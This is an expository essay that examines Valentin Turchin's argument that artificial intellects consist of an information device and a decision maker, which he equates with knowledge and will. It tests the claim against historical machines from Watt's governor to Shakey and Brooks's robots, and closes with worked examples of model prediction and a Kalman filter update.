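# Two-part cybernetic models of agents and what they show about knowledge and will

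## The argument from two-part machines

A two-part cybernetic model describes an agent, meaning anything that acts to reach goals, as an information device joined to a decision maker. The information device collects, stores and processes information about the world. The decision maker keeps the goals and uses that information to choose actions to reach them. In a car's navigation system, for example, the map and the estimate of the car's position roughly correspond to the information device, and the destination and route-picking procedure to the decision maker.

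Models of this kind come from cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The field studies how a system functions more than what it is made of, so the same diagram can describe a boiler, a nervous system or a company. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, consider its explanation of purpose probably its most important innovation. Cyberneticians explained purposeful behaviour by describing how a system uses information to stay near a preferred state when outside influences push it away.

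Some cyberneticians thought such models were relevant to old questions in philosophy. One was the physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin (1931–2010). In *The Cybernetic Ontology of Action* (*Kybernetes*, 1993), he argued that the two parts of an artificial intellect are what people call knowledge and will in their own case, and that building such machines supports Arthur Schopenhauer's doctrine that the world is will and representation.

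### Turchin and the Principia Cybernetica project

Turchin worked in physics and programming before he turned to philosophy. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin*, written in 1990 by his collaborator Cliff Joslyn, he took three degrees in theoretical physics and studied neutrons and solids before moving in the 1960s to the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. There he wrote Refal, an early programming language for artificial intelligence. He was also a dissident, and he lost his laboratory because of a critique of totalitarianism that he wrote in 1968 and that circulated underground. He later founded the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International. The Soviet authorities expelled him and his family in 1977, and he joined the City University of New York two years later.

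The 1993 paper is part of the Principia Cybernetica Project. Turchin wanted many people to collaborate on a complete philosophical system based on cybernetics and evolution, and Joslyn, a systems theorist, proposed using hypertext and electronic mail to do it. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web's *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project*, Joslyn began publicising the plan on a mailing list in the autumn of 1989, and the physicist and systems theorist Francis Heylighen joined the two of them as an editor the next spring. The founding manifesto set off a sometimes heated debate on the list. In July 1993 the project put its material on a web server, the first in Belgium.

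The project's name echoes *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The Principia Cybernetica Web's *Overview of Principia Cybernetica* lists a metaphysics, an epistemology and an ethics among the system's components. The metaphysics takes actions or processes, rather than material things, as the basic constituents of reality. On his biographical page, Francis Heylighen calls the project "essentially dormant" after Turchin's death, though he still works from an ontology of actions.

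### The steps of the argument

Laid out in order, Turchin's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Artificial models of intellect consist of an information device and a decision maker.
2. When we think of ourselves in the same terms, we call the information device our knowledge and the decision maker our will.
3. "There is nothing beyond it": knowledge and will exhaust what there is to find.
4. The practice of building artificial intellects therefore bears out Schopenhauer's formula that the world is will and representation.

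Immanuel Kant argued that space, time and causality are forms the mind gives to experience, so we know things only as they appear to us. He used the term "thing-in-itself" for what would remain of a thing without everything the senses can teach us about it, and he held that we can know nothing positive about it. Schopenhauer, whose *The World as Will and Representation* came out at the end of 1818, agreed that the world we perceive is representation, the world as it appears to a knowing subject. But he thought that each of us has access to the thing-in-itself in one case, our own, where we find it to be will. In the Principia Cybernetica Web's *From Kant to Schopenhauer*, Turchin explains the appeal of this answer with a thought experiment in which an observer can decipher a person's brain signals. The observer might read the person's thoughts and intentions but would still not perceive their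 will, which the person knows from within.

Turchin uses the two-part machines to support Schopenhauer's formula, which the 1993 paper then changes to "the world is action and representation". The Principia Cybernetica Web's *Action* gives a reason. Will shows itself in action, and different subjects may represent the same action differently, but the action itself either took place or did not. Turchin keeps Schopenhauer's pairing of something that acts with a picture of the world.

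Read as a deduction, the argument has obvious gaps. Its first three steps concern machines and people, but its conclusion concerns the world, most of which is neither, and nothing links the make-up of an agent to the make-up of everything. A smaller gap is the move from "knowledge" to "representation". An unfinished note from the same year, *Knowledge and will* (Joslyn and Turchin, 1993), partly closes this one by saying that we think of knowledge as a representation of the world in the mind.

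A gentler reading fits Turchin's general view of science better. He held that people guess theories rather than deduce them directly from experience, then justify them by the predictions they help make, and that metaphysics supplies a basis for such guesses. On that view, Schopenhauer's formula is an old guess, and the success of two-part machines is evidence for it from more than a century later. This evidence has weight only if the result could have been different. The formula would have looked worse if engineers had built a working intellect in which nothing kept a goal, or if every attempt had failed until they added a third ingredient. The weight of the evidence therefore depends largely on whether "information device" and "decision maker" describe parts that engineers found they needed, or are labels that an observer can attach to any machine.

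Identifying the two parts with knowledge and will raises a similar worry, though the identification has real support in ordinary thought. Joslyn and Turchin point out that we distinguish what we believe from what we want, and they borrow an example from an American philosopher whom they do not name, who said that however carefully you study a railway timetable, you will not find in it where you want to go. What we know limits our options, and something else settles which one we take. That seems right, and it gives a reason to expect any adequate model of a person to contain both elements. But the Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which Turchin and Joslyn wrote in 1989, had already defined knowledge as a model inside a cybernetic system and will as an agency that chooses among possible actions. Anyone who accepts those definitions will find knowledge and will in a two-part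 machine without further inquiry. The machines can teach us something about knowledge and will only if the words keep the meanings they had before cybernetics redefined them.

### A thermostat taken apart

A thermostat that regulates the heating of a house is the simplest machine on which to try the two-part description. Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, contrasts it with a railway signalman, who pulls levers to move distant signals and switches. Snow may have bent a signal arm or frost may have jammed a switch, so each has a telltale in the signal tower that shows its actual position, and the signalman acts on what he sees there. The thermostat uses the same kind of feedback, but with no human in the circuit.

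Suppose a householder sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. This is the set point, the value the controller is built to maintain. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the measurement with the set point. Below 20 degrees it turns the heating on, and otherwise it leaves the heating off. The heat warms the room, and the sensor's new reading determines what the thermostat does next. Feedback is this return of an action's measured effect to the system that acted. Engineers call it negative when it opposes the deviation from the set point, as it does here. Heylighen and Joslyn note that a sensitive thermostat may start heating after the temperature falls by a tenth of a degree, so it doesn't need advance information about the weather outside.

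Heylighen and Joslyn also give the simplest mathematical form of feedback. Let Δy be the deviation of the room from its set point. Then

Δy(t + Δt) = k · Δy(t),

where a negative k stands for negative feedback. Take k = −0.5 and a room that starts 2 degrees too cold. At the next step it is 1 degree too warm, then half a degree too cold, and the error dies away. With k = −1.5 the same room goes from 2 degrees too cold to 3 too warm to 4.5 too cold. Heylighen and Joslyn write that negative feedback suppresses any deviation, but in this equation that holds only while k lies between −1 and 0. A controller can push in the right direction every time and still make matters worse by pushing too hard. Wiener had this failure in view when he warned that a badly designed thermostat may send the temperature of a house into violent oscillation.

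The sensor plainly belongs to the information device, and the set point, as the machine's only goal, belongs to the decision maker. The comparison is harder to place because it needs both the reading and the goal. Heylighen and Joslyn list it under information processing, but in the same sentence they describe it as "deciding" whether the room is colder than desired. One could split it, giving the subtraction to the information device and the rule "if too cold, heat" to the decision maker. But then the information device would already contain the goal, and its output would no longer be information about the world alone. Turchin's description fits better with an assignment in which the sensor supplies a temperature and everything after that belongs to the decision maker.

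On that assignment, the information device is very simple. It collects one number, and in the plainest thermostats it stores nothing. It can become more complex without any change to the goal. Heylighen and Joslyn imagine a second sensor outside the house, which lets the thermostat start heating before a cold spell reaches the room. Engineers call this feedforward, and it depends on anticipating what a disturbance will do. The thermostat can therefore make a new kind of error, such as heating against the coming cold when someone in the room has just switched on the oven.

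The goal can also become more complicated. In another of their examples, an infrared sensor detects whether anybody is in the room, and a higher controller sets the thermostat warmer or cooler accordingly. The thermostat's set point is now the output of a decision based on information. Someone looking only at the lower circuit would call the set point a goal, but someone looking at the whole arrangement would call it a means to keeping people comfortable without wasting fuel.

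A machine's two parts may not be physically separate. In many older thermostats, a single strip made of two bonded metals senses, compares and switches. It bends as the temperature changes until it closes an electrical contact, and turning the dial alters how far it has to bend. Heylighen and Joslyn allow for such cases by saying that the components in their scheme are functional and may or may not match structural units. Turchin's premise needs the same allowance, or the thermostat is a counterexample. But the allowance weakens the premise, because functions are easier to find than parts. Heylighen and Joslyn remark that their own diagram of the control loop is symmetrical, so that if it is rotated by 180 degrees, the environment becomes the system and the disturbances become the goal. The thermostat counts as the controller because of an imbalance of power. Its faint signals release a great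 deal of heat, while the walls weaken the effect of the weather.

Heylighen and Joslyn observe that no thermostat could control anything without walls and fuel, which somewhat weakens the claim that there is nothing beyond the two parts. Turchin can fairly reply that he was describing intellect, and that the furnace corresponds to muscle. But this reply narrows the claim, because knowledge and will might make up the whole of an intellect and still leave out much of the agent, as well as the world.

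Wiener's comparison with human beings suggests something else that the two-part model may leave out. He describes two patients with strong muscles who cannot organise their movements. One has lost much of the sensation from his legs through damage to the spinal cord; he watches the ground as he walks and totters if blindfolded. The other has normal sensation, but when he reaches for a cigarette his hand swings past it and back again in wider and wider arcs, without picking it up. Wiener thought it likely that this patient's injury, in the cerebellum, had disturbed the proportioning of the muscular response to the incoming information. Both men know what they want. The two-part model describes the first patient well, because he lacks information. The second has the information and the goal but has trouble using the information to reach the goal. A defender of the model can assign the proportioning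 to the decision maker, but the decision maker then has to do more than keep goals and choose. Wiener adds that we will to pick up the cigarette and do not will the movements of particular muscles, so much of the machinery that carries out a choice lies outside what is ordinarily called the will.

Even a thermostat raises questions about Turchin's argument. Engineers who set out to imitate intellect may have built information devices and decision makers, or Turchin may have read that division into their work. A thermostat's sensor holds a number that varies with the room's temperature, but it is unclear whether this, or anything more elaborate of the same kind, amounts to knowing. A set point chosen by a householder may or may not give the thermostat a purpose of its own, and switching on the heat by a fixed rule may not amount to willing. Because the thermostat has to compare the reading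 with the goal, it is also unclear when the two parts can be separated. Even if all these questions are settled in Turchin's favour, someone still has to explain why success in building such machines should tell us what the world is.

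## What the early machines contained

Turchin's first premise is that artificial models of intellect consist of an information device and a decision maker. This is a claim about engineering, so one can check it by examining what signals each machine received, what it stored, what set its goal and what produced its actions. By 1993, when Turchin wrote, designers had developed several different kinds of machine. Some have both parts, at least one has a goal but no model of the world, and in others it is hard to identify either part.

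### Watt's governor

James Watt borrowed a mechanism from windmills to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed while the load on the engine varied. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. When it slows down, they drop. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so rising arms partly close the valve and falling arms open it.

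Watt's governor, which was not meant to imitate a mind, entered the philosophy of mind because Tim van Gelder, in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), offered it as a better guide to cognition than the digital computer. He compared it with an imaginary "computational governor" that would measure the speed of the flywheel, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate the necessary change in pressure and in the valve, adjust the valve and start again. This design would follow Turchin's recipe, with measurements on one side and a desired speed and a procedure on the other. Watt's governor does the same job without performing any of these steps separately. Van Gelder concluded that it works without representations, meaning internal states that stand in for something else and so enable a system to behave appropriately towards that thing.

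The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), accepted that definition and argued that the angle of the arms satisfies it. He divided the governor into three components that work on different physical principles. Steam pressure and mechanical resistance determine the flywheel's speed, centrifugal force turns that speed into an arm angle, and the linkage turns the angle into a valve opening. The valve cannot respond to the flywheel's speed directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the linkage could use.

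Van Gelder had observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that the word doesn't matter, since anyone who explains that the arms rise with the speed and so close the valve is already treating the arms' angle as a stand-in for the speed. Van Gelder had also said that a correlation between two things isn't enough to make one represent the other. Bechtel agreed, and added that some other part must use the correlated state because of the information it carries, as the valve does in the governor.

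Van Gelder then questioned whether there is even a correlation. Simplified a little, the equation of motion for the arms is

d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, Ω the speed of the spindle, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and r a friction constant. The speed appears in the formula for the arms' acceleration, so it does not fix their angle at each moment. Only when the arms have settled do the terms for motion vanish, which leaves cos θ = g/(lΩ²). With arms half a metre long, a steady 5 radians per second gives an angle of about 38 degrees, and a steady 6 gives about 57. While the engine is speeding up, the arms lag behind, and the same speed can go with many different angles.

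Bechtel didn't think the lag mattered, because a representation can be late or wrong. He cited the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that something is a representation because of its function for whatever uses it. An instrument built to detect radiation leaks would still represent leaks if it had only ever given false alarms. Van Gelder's last and, in his view, deepest objection was that the arm angle and the engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to describe. Bechtel answered that one thing can stand in for another while the two are coupled.

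Bechtel has the stronger argument about lag, since a mercury thermometer also lags behind the temperature it measures. But his test is so easy to pass that the position of the float in a cistern would count as a representation of the water level. If Turchin's information device needs only a representation in this sense, almost any regulator contains one.

Neither philosopher's position helps much with the other half of Turchin's premise. The computational governor stores a desired speed, but Watt's governor has no part that does so. When the load on the engine increases, the engine needs more steam, so the valve must stay further open. This requires the arms to hang lower, which they do only if the spindle turns more slowly, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed than before. Its running speed depends on the load, the steam and the dimensions of the whole mechanism. An engineer can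 change that speed by altering the linkage, but the linkage also carries the signal and moves the valve. The mechanism roughly achieves Watt's goal without containing a separate copy of it.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter intended to imitate living things. By the end of 1949 he had built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, at his home in Bristol. He wanted to find out whether the complexity of the brain's functions depends more on how richly its units connect than on how many it has, and he began with just two units. He calculated that a thousand units could be connected in about 10^300,000 ways.

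*The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) describes the robot as a model of elementary reflex behaviour with two receptors, two nerve cells and two effectors. The receptors are a photocell that always faces the same way as the front wheel and a switch that closes when something displaces the shell. The "nerve cells" are two vacuum tubes, each operating a relay. The effectors are a driving motor and a steering motor. Together these parts produce four kinds of behaviour.

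| Condition | Steering motor | Driving motor | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Full speed | Half speed | Loops around the room while the photocell scans it |
| Moderate light | Stopped | Full speed | Runs towards the light |
| Very bright light | Half speed | Full speed | Swerves away |
| Shell displaced | Alternates between full and half speed | Alternates between half and full speed | Turns and pushes until free |

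The last row shows how much Walter did with few parts. When the shell switch closes, it feeds the output of the second tube back into the first, which turns the amplifier into an oscillator. The circuit then can't amplify the signal from the photocell, so the robot stops responding to light until it has cleared the obstacle. Walter didn't need a separate rule to put obstacles ahead of lights.

The tortoises stored almost nothing. The oscillation continued for a second or so after the shell swung free, and Walter called this a brief memory of the obstacle. In *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), the roboticist Owen Holland examined a time-exposure photograph in which a candle on Elsie's back traces the tortoise's path around an obstacle. He found that the path was consistent with such a memory but was not clear evidence of one. The tortoises could not learn from experience, and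 Walter designed an additional mechanism for that.

No component held a goal either. According to Walter's operating notes, which Holland prints in full, the robot seeks an optimum light rather than a maximum. A moderate light affects the second relay only after both tubes have amplified the signal, while a bright light is strong enough to switch the first relay after one stage of amplification. The circuit's sensitivity therefore determines the preferred brightness. A run-down battery makes the circuit less sensitive, so the bright lamp in the hutch where the tortoise recharges no longer repels it. Only a voltage has changed, but an observer would naturally say that the tortoise now wants to go home.

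In the notes, Walter warned against reading goals into the robot's behaviour. When lightweight objects stood between the robot and a lamp, it pushed them aside, and over time it sometimes seemed to have arranged them neatly against the wall. Walter remarked that this looked like sensible tidying but resulted from simple reflexes interacting. He also had a simple explanation for the robot's apparent choice between two equal lights. Its rotating photocell detected one light before the other, and the robot set off towards that one without comparing them.

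Holland's study also gives reasons for caution about how well the machines worked. In a newsreel of the first two tortoises, one failed to respond properly to an obstacle, and someone had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering for the shot of her heading straight for her hutch. Still, the surviving photographs and circuit diagram leave little doubt about the basic design. The photocell is recognisably a sensor, but the two amplifiers that process its signal also do everything Turchin would assign to a decision maker.

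### Ashby's homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at the Barnwood House mental hospital in Gloucester, built the homeostat, a machine that has a goal but no knowledge of its surroundings. He demonstrated it in 1948. Time's *The Thinking Machine* describes four boxes resembling storage batteries, each with a small magnet swinging above it like a compass needle, and reports that Ashby considered the machine the closest thing to a synthetic human brain yet designed.

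In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to explain how the nervous system produces adaptive behaviour if it is only a mechanism. His answer starts from essential variables, his term for quantities, such as body temperature or blood sugar, that must stay within certain limits if an animal is to survive. He considered behaviour adaptive when it keeps these variables within their limits. In the homeostat, the positions of the four magnets serve as the essential variables, and the limit for each is a certain distance from the centre.

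Each unit sends out a current that depends on the position of its magnet. The current goes to the other three units and back to the unit itself, so four currents act on every magnet. An operator can set the strength and direction of each of these 16 currents, which makes 32 adjustments. Some combinations of settings are stable, so the magnets return to the centre after a push. In an unstable combination, a small displacement grows until the magnets swing to their extremes.

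A simplified homeostat with two units shows the difference. Let x and y be the deviations of the two magnets, and suppose that each unit pulls its own magnet back towards the centre while pushing the other's away from it with strength b:

dx/dt = −x + b·y  
dy/dt = −y + b·x.

If someone pushes both magnets equally far to the same side, then x = y and each deviation changes at the rate (b − 1)x. With b = 0.5, the deviations shrink toward zero. With b = 2, they grow, and the magnets will not return unless b changes.

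Ashby made the machine change such values by itself. According to the website Strix Research, he replaced the hand settings with four stepping switches, one for each unit. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four together give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. He took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. Only when a unit's magnet passes a critical distance from the centre does a relay move the switch to its next position, which gives the unit a new random setting. If that setting is also unstable, the magnet goes out of bounds again and the switch takes another step. This continues until the machine reaches a combination that keeps all the magnets within their limits.

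Ashby's homeostat had two feedback loops. The inner loop moved the magnets, and the outer loop changed the inner one whenever it failed to keep them steady. Ashby called a system with this second loop "ultrastable". If he reversed a connection in a homeostat that had settled, a current that had steadied a magnet would drive it off centre. The switches would then step until the machine was stable again, even though he had not built in a remedy for that particular fault.

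The homeostat fits Turchin's description of a decision maker better than the governor or the tortoise does. Its limits are built into relays, separate from the connections that the machine changes to stay within them. But the choice uses hardly any information about the world. The outer loop detects only that a magnet has gone too far, and the next setting is random. The machine keeps no list of the settings that have failed. The switch positions do record something, since a combination that has lasted must suit the present conditions, but the machine does not use them to predict what will happen. Walter joked that the homeostat was like a cat by the fire, which stirs only when disturbed and then finds another comfortable position.

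Adaptation of this kind therefore doesn't require a world model. But without one, the machine has to try a bad setting to discover that it is bad, and the number of combinations grows quickly as units are added. Ten units would have 25¹⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion. Ashby also found that the proportion of stable combinations falls as more variables interact, so larger machines would need far more trials. An animal that met a predator could not survive many failed trials. A machine with a world model could reject some actions without trying them.

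### Designs with a model of the world

Walter and Ashby both belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining club founded in 1949 for people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". Another member, the physicist Donald MacKay, published a series of diagrams in the 1950s showing how information might flow through an artificial agent, in papers including *Towards an Information-Flow Model of Human Behaviour* (1956). In the basic scheme, receptors indicate the present state of affairs, and a different element indicates the goal. A comparator measures the mismatch between them, and a selector uses the result to choose an action that should reduce the mismatch.

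MacKay added an organising system for agents in a complicated world, which builds internal responses that match regularities in the incoming signals. He took the state of this system to be the agent's representation of its world. For example, a creature that has adapted to a room with a step is ready to lift its feet at the right place. Both of Turchin's parts are present in these diagrams, though MacKay understood the representation in terms of readiness to act. He was proposing ways to build and think about an agent, and a diagram isn't evidence that the corresponding machine works. He also wrote about whether a mechanism can choose freely.

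The American psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram arrived at a similar division because they were dissatisfied with theories of learning. Edward Tolman had argued that a rat in a maze acquires a kind of map. A critic, Edwin Guthrie, complained that this left the rat lost in thought at the junction, because a map does not make anything move. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the three psychologists tried to fill this gap with two concepts. The Image is all the organised knowledge an organism has about itself and its world. A Plan is a process that controls the order in which the organism carries out a series of operations, much as a program does for a computer.

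The basic unit of a Plan is a loop called TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". For example, a person hammering a nail tests whether it is flush with the surface. If it sticks up, they hammer it and test again, and they stop when it is flush. Hammering is made of smaller loops for lifting the hammer and striking, so a Plan can have many levels. Each TOTE resembles the loop in a thermostat, but a person can choose, combine and abandon Plans based on what the Image contains.

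Guthrie's complaint makes the same point as Joslyn and Turchin's railway timetable. But Miller and his colleagues divided the agent differently from Turchin. They put a person's values in the Image, along with the facts the person has learned. They assigned intention to the Plan, and understood it as the unfinished part of a Plan that the person has begun to carry out. They therefore grouped what someone cares about with knowledge, leaving only the carrying out in the part Turchin would call will.

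The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes came closest to stating Turchin's premise explicitly. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) divides intelligence into an epistemological part and a heuristic part. The epistemological part represents the world in such a form that solutions to problems follow from the facts represented. The heuristic part uses this information to solve the problem and decide what to do. McCarthy and Hayes separated the two so that researchers could ask what a program needs to know about, say, doors and keys without first settling how it would search for an answer.

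But this too is not quite a division between knowledge and will. McCarthy's earlier proposal, *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), works through the case of someone who is at home and needs to get to the airport. The premises include a sentence saying that the person wants to be at the airport, along with sentences about where the car is and which places one can drive between. The program deduces an action from all of them. A goal of this sort is in the information store, and the deciding part contains only a method of inference.

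Shakey, a wheeled robot developed at the Stanford Research Institute between 1966 and 1972, had everything Turchin's premise requires. It carried a television camera, a range finder and bump detectors, and moved among large blocks in a set of plain rooms. Its computer kept a model of these surroundings as a list of sentences in formal logic. When a person gave it a task, the system turned the task into another sentence. A program called STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, then looked for a sequence of actions that would make that sentence true.

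Suppose the robot is in room A, a box is in room B, a door joins the rooms, and the goal is to get the box into room A. For each action, STRIPS has a list of conditions that must hold beforehand, a list of sentences to delete from the model afterwards and a list of sentences to add. STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the model and fails, because in the model the box is in room B. It then looks for an action that would add the missing sentence and finds "push the box through the door". The robot must be next to the box to push it, so getting there becomes a new goal, which requires entering room B. The finished plan is to go through the door, go to the box and push it back through the door. STRIPS works this out by changing copies of the model, before anything moves.

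Another program carried out the plan and checked the results, and it could repeat a failed step or skip one that had become unnecessary. One can change either Shakey's task or its record of the rooms without altering the other, which is impossible with a governor. The search procedure is separate from both, so Shakey could just as well count as a three-part machine. Turchin gets two parts by grouping the goal with the choosing, which is reasonable, but the program's design doesn't require it. His phrase about a decision maker that keeps goals also fits loosely, since people gave Shakey its tasks one at a time.

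### Brooks's layered robots

In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the older approach to building robots, in which perception delivers a description of the world, a central system uses it to make a plan, and the motors carry out the plan. *Horizontal Layers of Control*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter by the psychologist Michael Dawson, calls this the sense-think-act cycle. Brooks thought that robots built this way spent too much effort on maintaining the description, when they could often look at the world again instead.

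His alternative, the subsumption architecture, is a stack of modules that each connect sensing to action. In Dawson's example, the lowest module drives the robot forward. The module above it steers, and together they make the robot wander. If the lower module stopped, the steering would still turn but the robot would go nowhere. Designers add behaviour by adding layers, which can override the ones below, while leaving the existing layers running. No module describes the world for all the others.

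Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. One set of behaviours found a can and drove the robot until its arm was in front of the can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began the reach when they stopped turning. A sensor between the fingers triggered the grasp. Herbert had no list of cans and no stored sentence about collecting them. Its designers had the goal, and they arranged the behaviours so that it would usually be met, as Watt had done with the arms and valve of his governor.

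Dawson thinks that part of the human brain works in a similar way, and he cites studies of vision as support. One patient with a brain injury could not describe the orientation or shape of anything she saw, but she could grasp objects and put them through slots at various angles as accurately as healthy people. Patients with damage to a different region can perceive shapes and orientations but can't use vision to guide their reach towards an object. In another experiment, healthy subjects did not notice an object move because they were shifting their gaze at the time, but their hands still adjusted to its new position.

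These findings count against a simple reading of Turchin's second step, in which we call the information device our knowledge. The information that guided the first patient's hand was in her nervous system, but she could not report it, and most people would hesitate to say she knew the angle of the slot. The same studies also give Turchin some support. Dawson interprets them as evidence for two visual systems, one that creates representations of what we perceive and another that controls action directly. If Dawson is right, people have something like an information device, along with pathways that bypass it.

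### Where the premise holds

The table compares the designs. An item counts as "separate" if a designer could change it without changing the others, whether or not it had its own hardware.

| Design | Separate information store | Separate goal | Separate choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's governor | No; the arm angle is a passing signal | No; the whole mechanism and its load fix the speed | No; the linkage also carries the signal |
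| Walter's tortoises | No, apart from a brief after-effect of obstacles | No; the circuit's sensitivity fixes the preferred light | No; the same tubes process signals and switch motors |
| Ashby's homeostat | No; the switches hold only the current settings | Yes; limits on the magnets | Yes; a random step after each failure |
| MacKay's schemes | Yes, where he includes an organising system | Yes | Yes |
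| Image and Plan | Yes | Partly; values belong to the Image and intentions to the Plan | Yes |
| McCarthy and Hayes's division | Yes | Not necessarily; a want can be one of the stored sentences | Yes |
| Shakey | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brooks's robots | No shared store | No; the designers build it into the layers | No central rule; layers override one another |

Turchin's premise holds for machines that plan with a model of the world, such as Shakey, and for MacKay's schemes. It also fits Image and Plan and the proposals of McCarthy and Hayes if one rearranges the goals somewhat. In control engineering, the filter Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 gave designers a separate device for estimating quantities they could not measure exactly. The premise is half true of the homeostat and false of the other machines, unless one accepts any sensor as an information device and any regular outcome as a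 goal.

Turchin could reply that governors and tortoises are too simple to count as models of intellect. That is a fair description of the governor, but it is harder to defend for the machines that Walter and Ashby built to investigate the brain, or for the robots that Brooks described as a route to intelligence. If Turchin excluded these machines because they lack one of his two parts, the premise would be true by definition rather than something engineers had discovered.

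A better defence looks at what the machines can do. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, whom Bechtel cites, argued that some tasks, such as long-range planning, are "representation-hungry" because the agent has to coordinate its behaviour with things that are not present. A tortoise needs no map to approach a lamp that its photocell can detect, but it cannot set out for a lamp in another room. Maja Matarić, who worked in Brooks's laboratory, faced this need when she built Toto, a robot that could return to places it had visited, so she gave it a map. Each landmark on the map was an active behaviour. When Toto was sent somewhere, a signal spread from the destination through the neighbouring landmarks to the robot's present position and indicated which way to go. Toto had stored information and a destination, but the elements that stored the map also worked out the route.

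## The information device and whether its contents are knowledge

Toto could find its way because its map linked landmarks in the order the robot would meet them. Turchin based his account of knowledge on this kind of match between something inside an agent and something outside it. Principia Cybernetica's *Knowledge*, which he wrote in 1991, defines a model as a system that mimics a process well enough for its user to predict the process without running it.

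### Turchin's modelling scheme

Let w₁ be the present state of the world and R a procedure for observing it, such as reading a thermometer. Applying R to w₁ gives a representation, r₁. An action a changes the world from w₁ to w₂. Inside the model, a procedure Mₐ imitates the action by turning r₁ into a new representation, r₂. The model is correct for this action if

Mₐ(R(w₁)) = R(w₂).

With a good model, an agent that observes the world and then calculates gets the same answer as it would by acting and then observing.

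Suppose that R consists of reading a room thermometer to the nearest degree, the action is running a heater for ten minutes, and the model's rule for this action is "add 2". The thermometer reads 18, so the model gives 20. The model passes the test if the thermometer reads 20 after the ten minutes, and fails if it reads 19. Principia Cybernetica's *Model* (1993), by Joslyn and Turchin, gives the same scheme in different letters, with the laws of nature in place of the agent's action. Mathematicians would call the match a kind of homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. Turchin's *Homomorphism* (1997) notes that the operation in group theory combines two elements of the same group, whereas in a model it combines a state with an action.

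The observing procedure always leaves something out. Principia Cybernetica's *Abstraction* presents this as useful, since it reduces the information the system has to process before it decides. But an exact Mₐ exists only if any two states with the same representation still share a representation after the action. Two rooms at 18 degrees, one with its window open, have the same representation if R records only temperature. Ten minutes of heating brings the closed room to 20 and the open one only to 19, so no rule that starts from "18" can be right about both. A designer can meet the condition by adding a window sensor, or can accept some wrong predictions.

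What can be left out of a model therefore depends on what the agent using it can do and observe. An agent that only runs the heater may need a different model of a room than an agent that also opens the window. This gives some meaning to the claim in the Principia Cybernetica Web's manifesto that knowledge apart from any subject is "a logical absurdity", which sounds extravagant on its own.

The scheme also assumes that observing the world does not change it, which is never strictly true. If a thermometer at 20 degrees, with the same heat capacity as a gram of water, is put into nine grams of water at 50 degrees and no heat escapes, both end up at 47 degrees. The thermometer correctly shows the water's current temperature, but that is three degrees lower than before the measurement. In a full bath the difference would be too small to notice. Turchin thought that one could always make the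 disturbance insignificant for objects of ordinary size, but not for atoms and smaller things.

Turchin also assumed that running the model does not affect the process it imitates. This holds when an astronomer calculates the positions of planets, but a published traffic forecast can turn out false because drivers read it and take another road. Turchin expected a similar problem when a system tries to describe itself. To allow for such cases, he let the modelling and the action run at the same time and influence each other, and asked only whether the predicted and observed representations agree at the end.

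### One update of a Kalman filter

Turchin's test has two results, agreement or failure. Real sensors are noisy, so even a good model's predictions will often be off by a fraction of a degree, and a device that discarded its model after every miss would soon have no models left. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track objects such as aircraft and spacecraft, instead uses the size of the miss to correct its estimate.

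The filter stores a state estimate, its best current value for something it cannot measure exactly, together with a variance, which is the average squared error to expect from that estimate. Suppose the estimate for a room is 18 degrees with a variance of 4, so that a typical error is the square root of 4, or 2 degrees. A sensor whose errors have a variance of 1 then gives a reading of 21. The filter first calculates its gain, the fraction of the gap between estimate and reading that it should close:

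K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 18 + 0.8 × (21 − 18) = 20.4

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8.

The estimate moves most of the way towards the reading because the sensor is more reliable than the old estimate. The new variance is smaller than that of either source because combining two independent sources gives a more precise estimate than using the better one alone.

Before the next reading, the filter predicts the temperature. If the heater runs for ten minutes, the rule "add 2" raises the estimate to 22.4. Draughts and other things the rule ignores make this estimate less certain, so the filter also increases the variance, say by 0.2, to 1. This step is Turchin's Mₐ with an allowance for error. If the next reading is 23, the gain is 0.5, and the new estimate is 22.7 with a variance of 0.5.

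The filter can discard each reading after using it. If the rules of change are linear and the errors follow normal distributions with known variances, the two stored numbers contain all the information in the past readings about the present temperature. They define what engineers call a belief state, a probability for each possible state of the world given everything observed and done so far.

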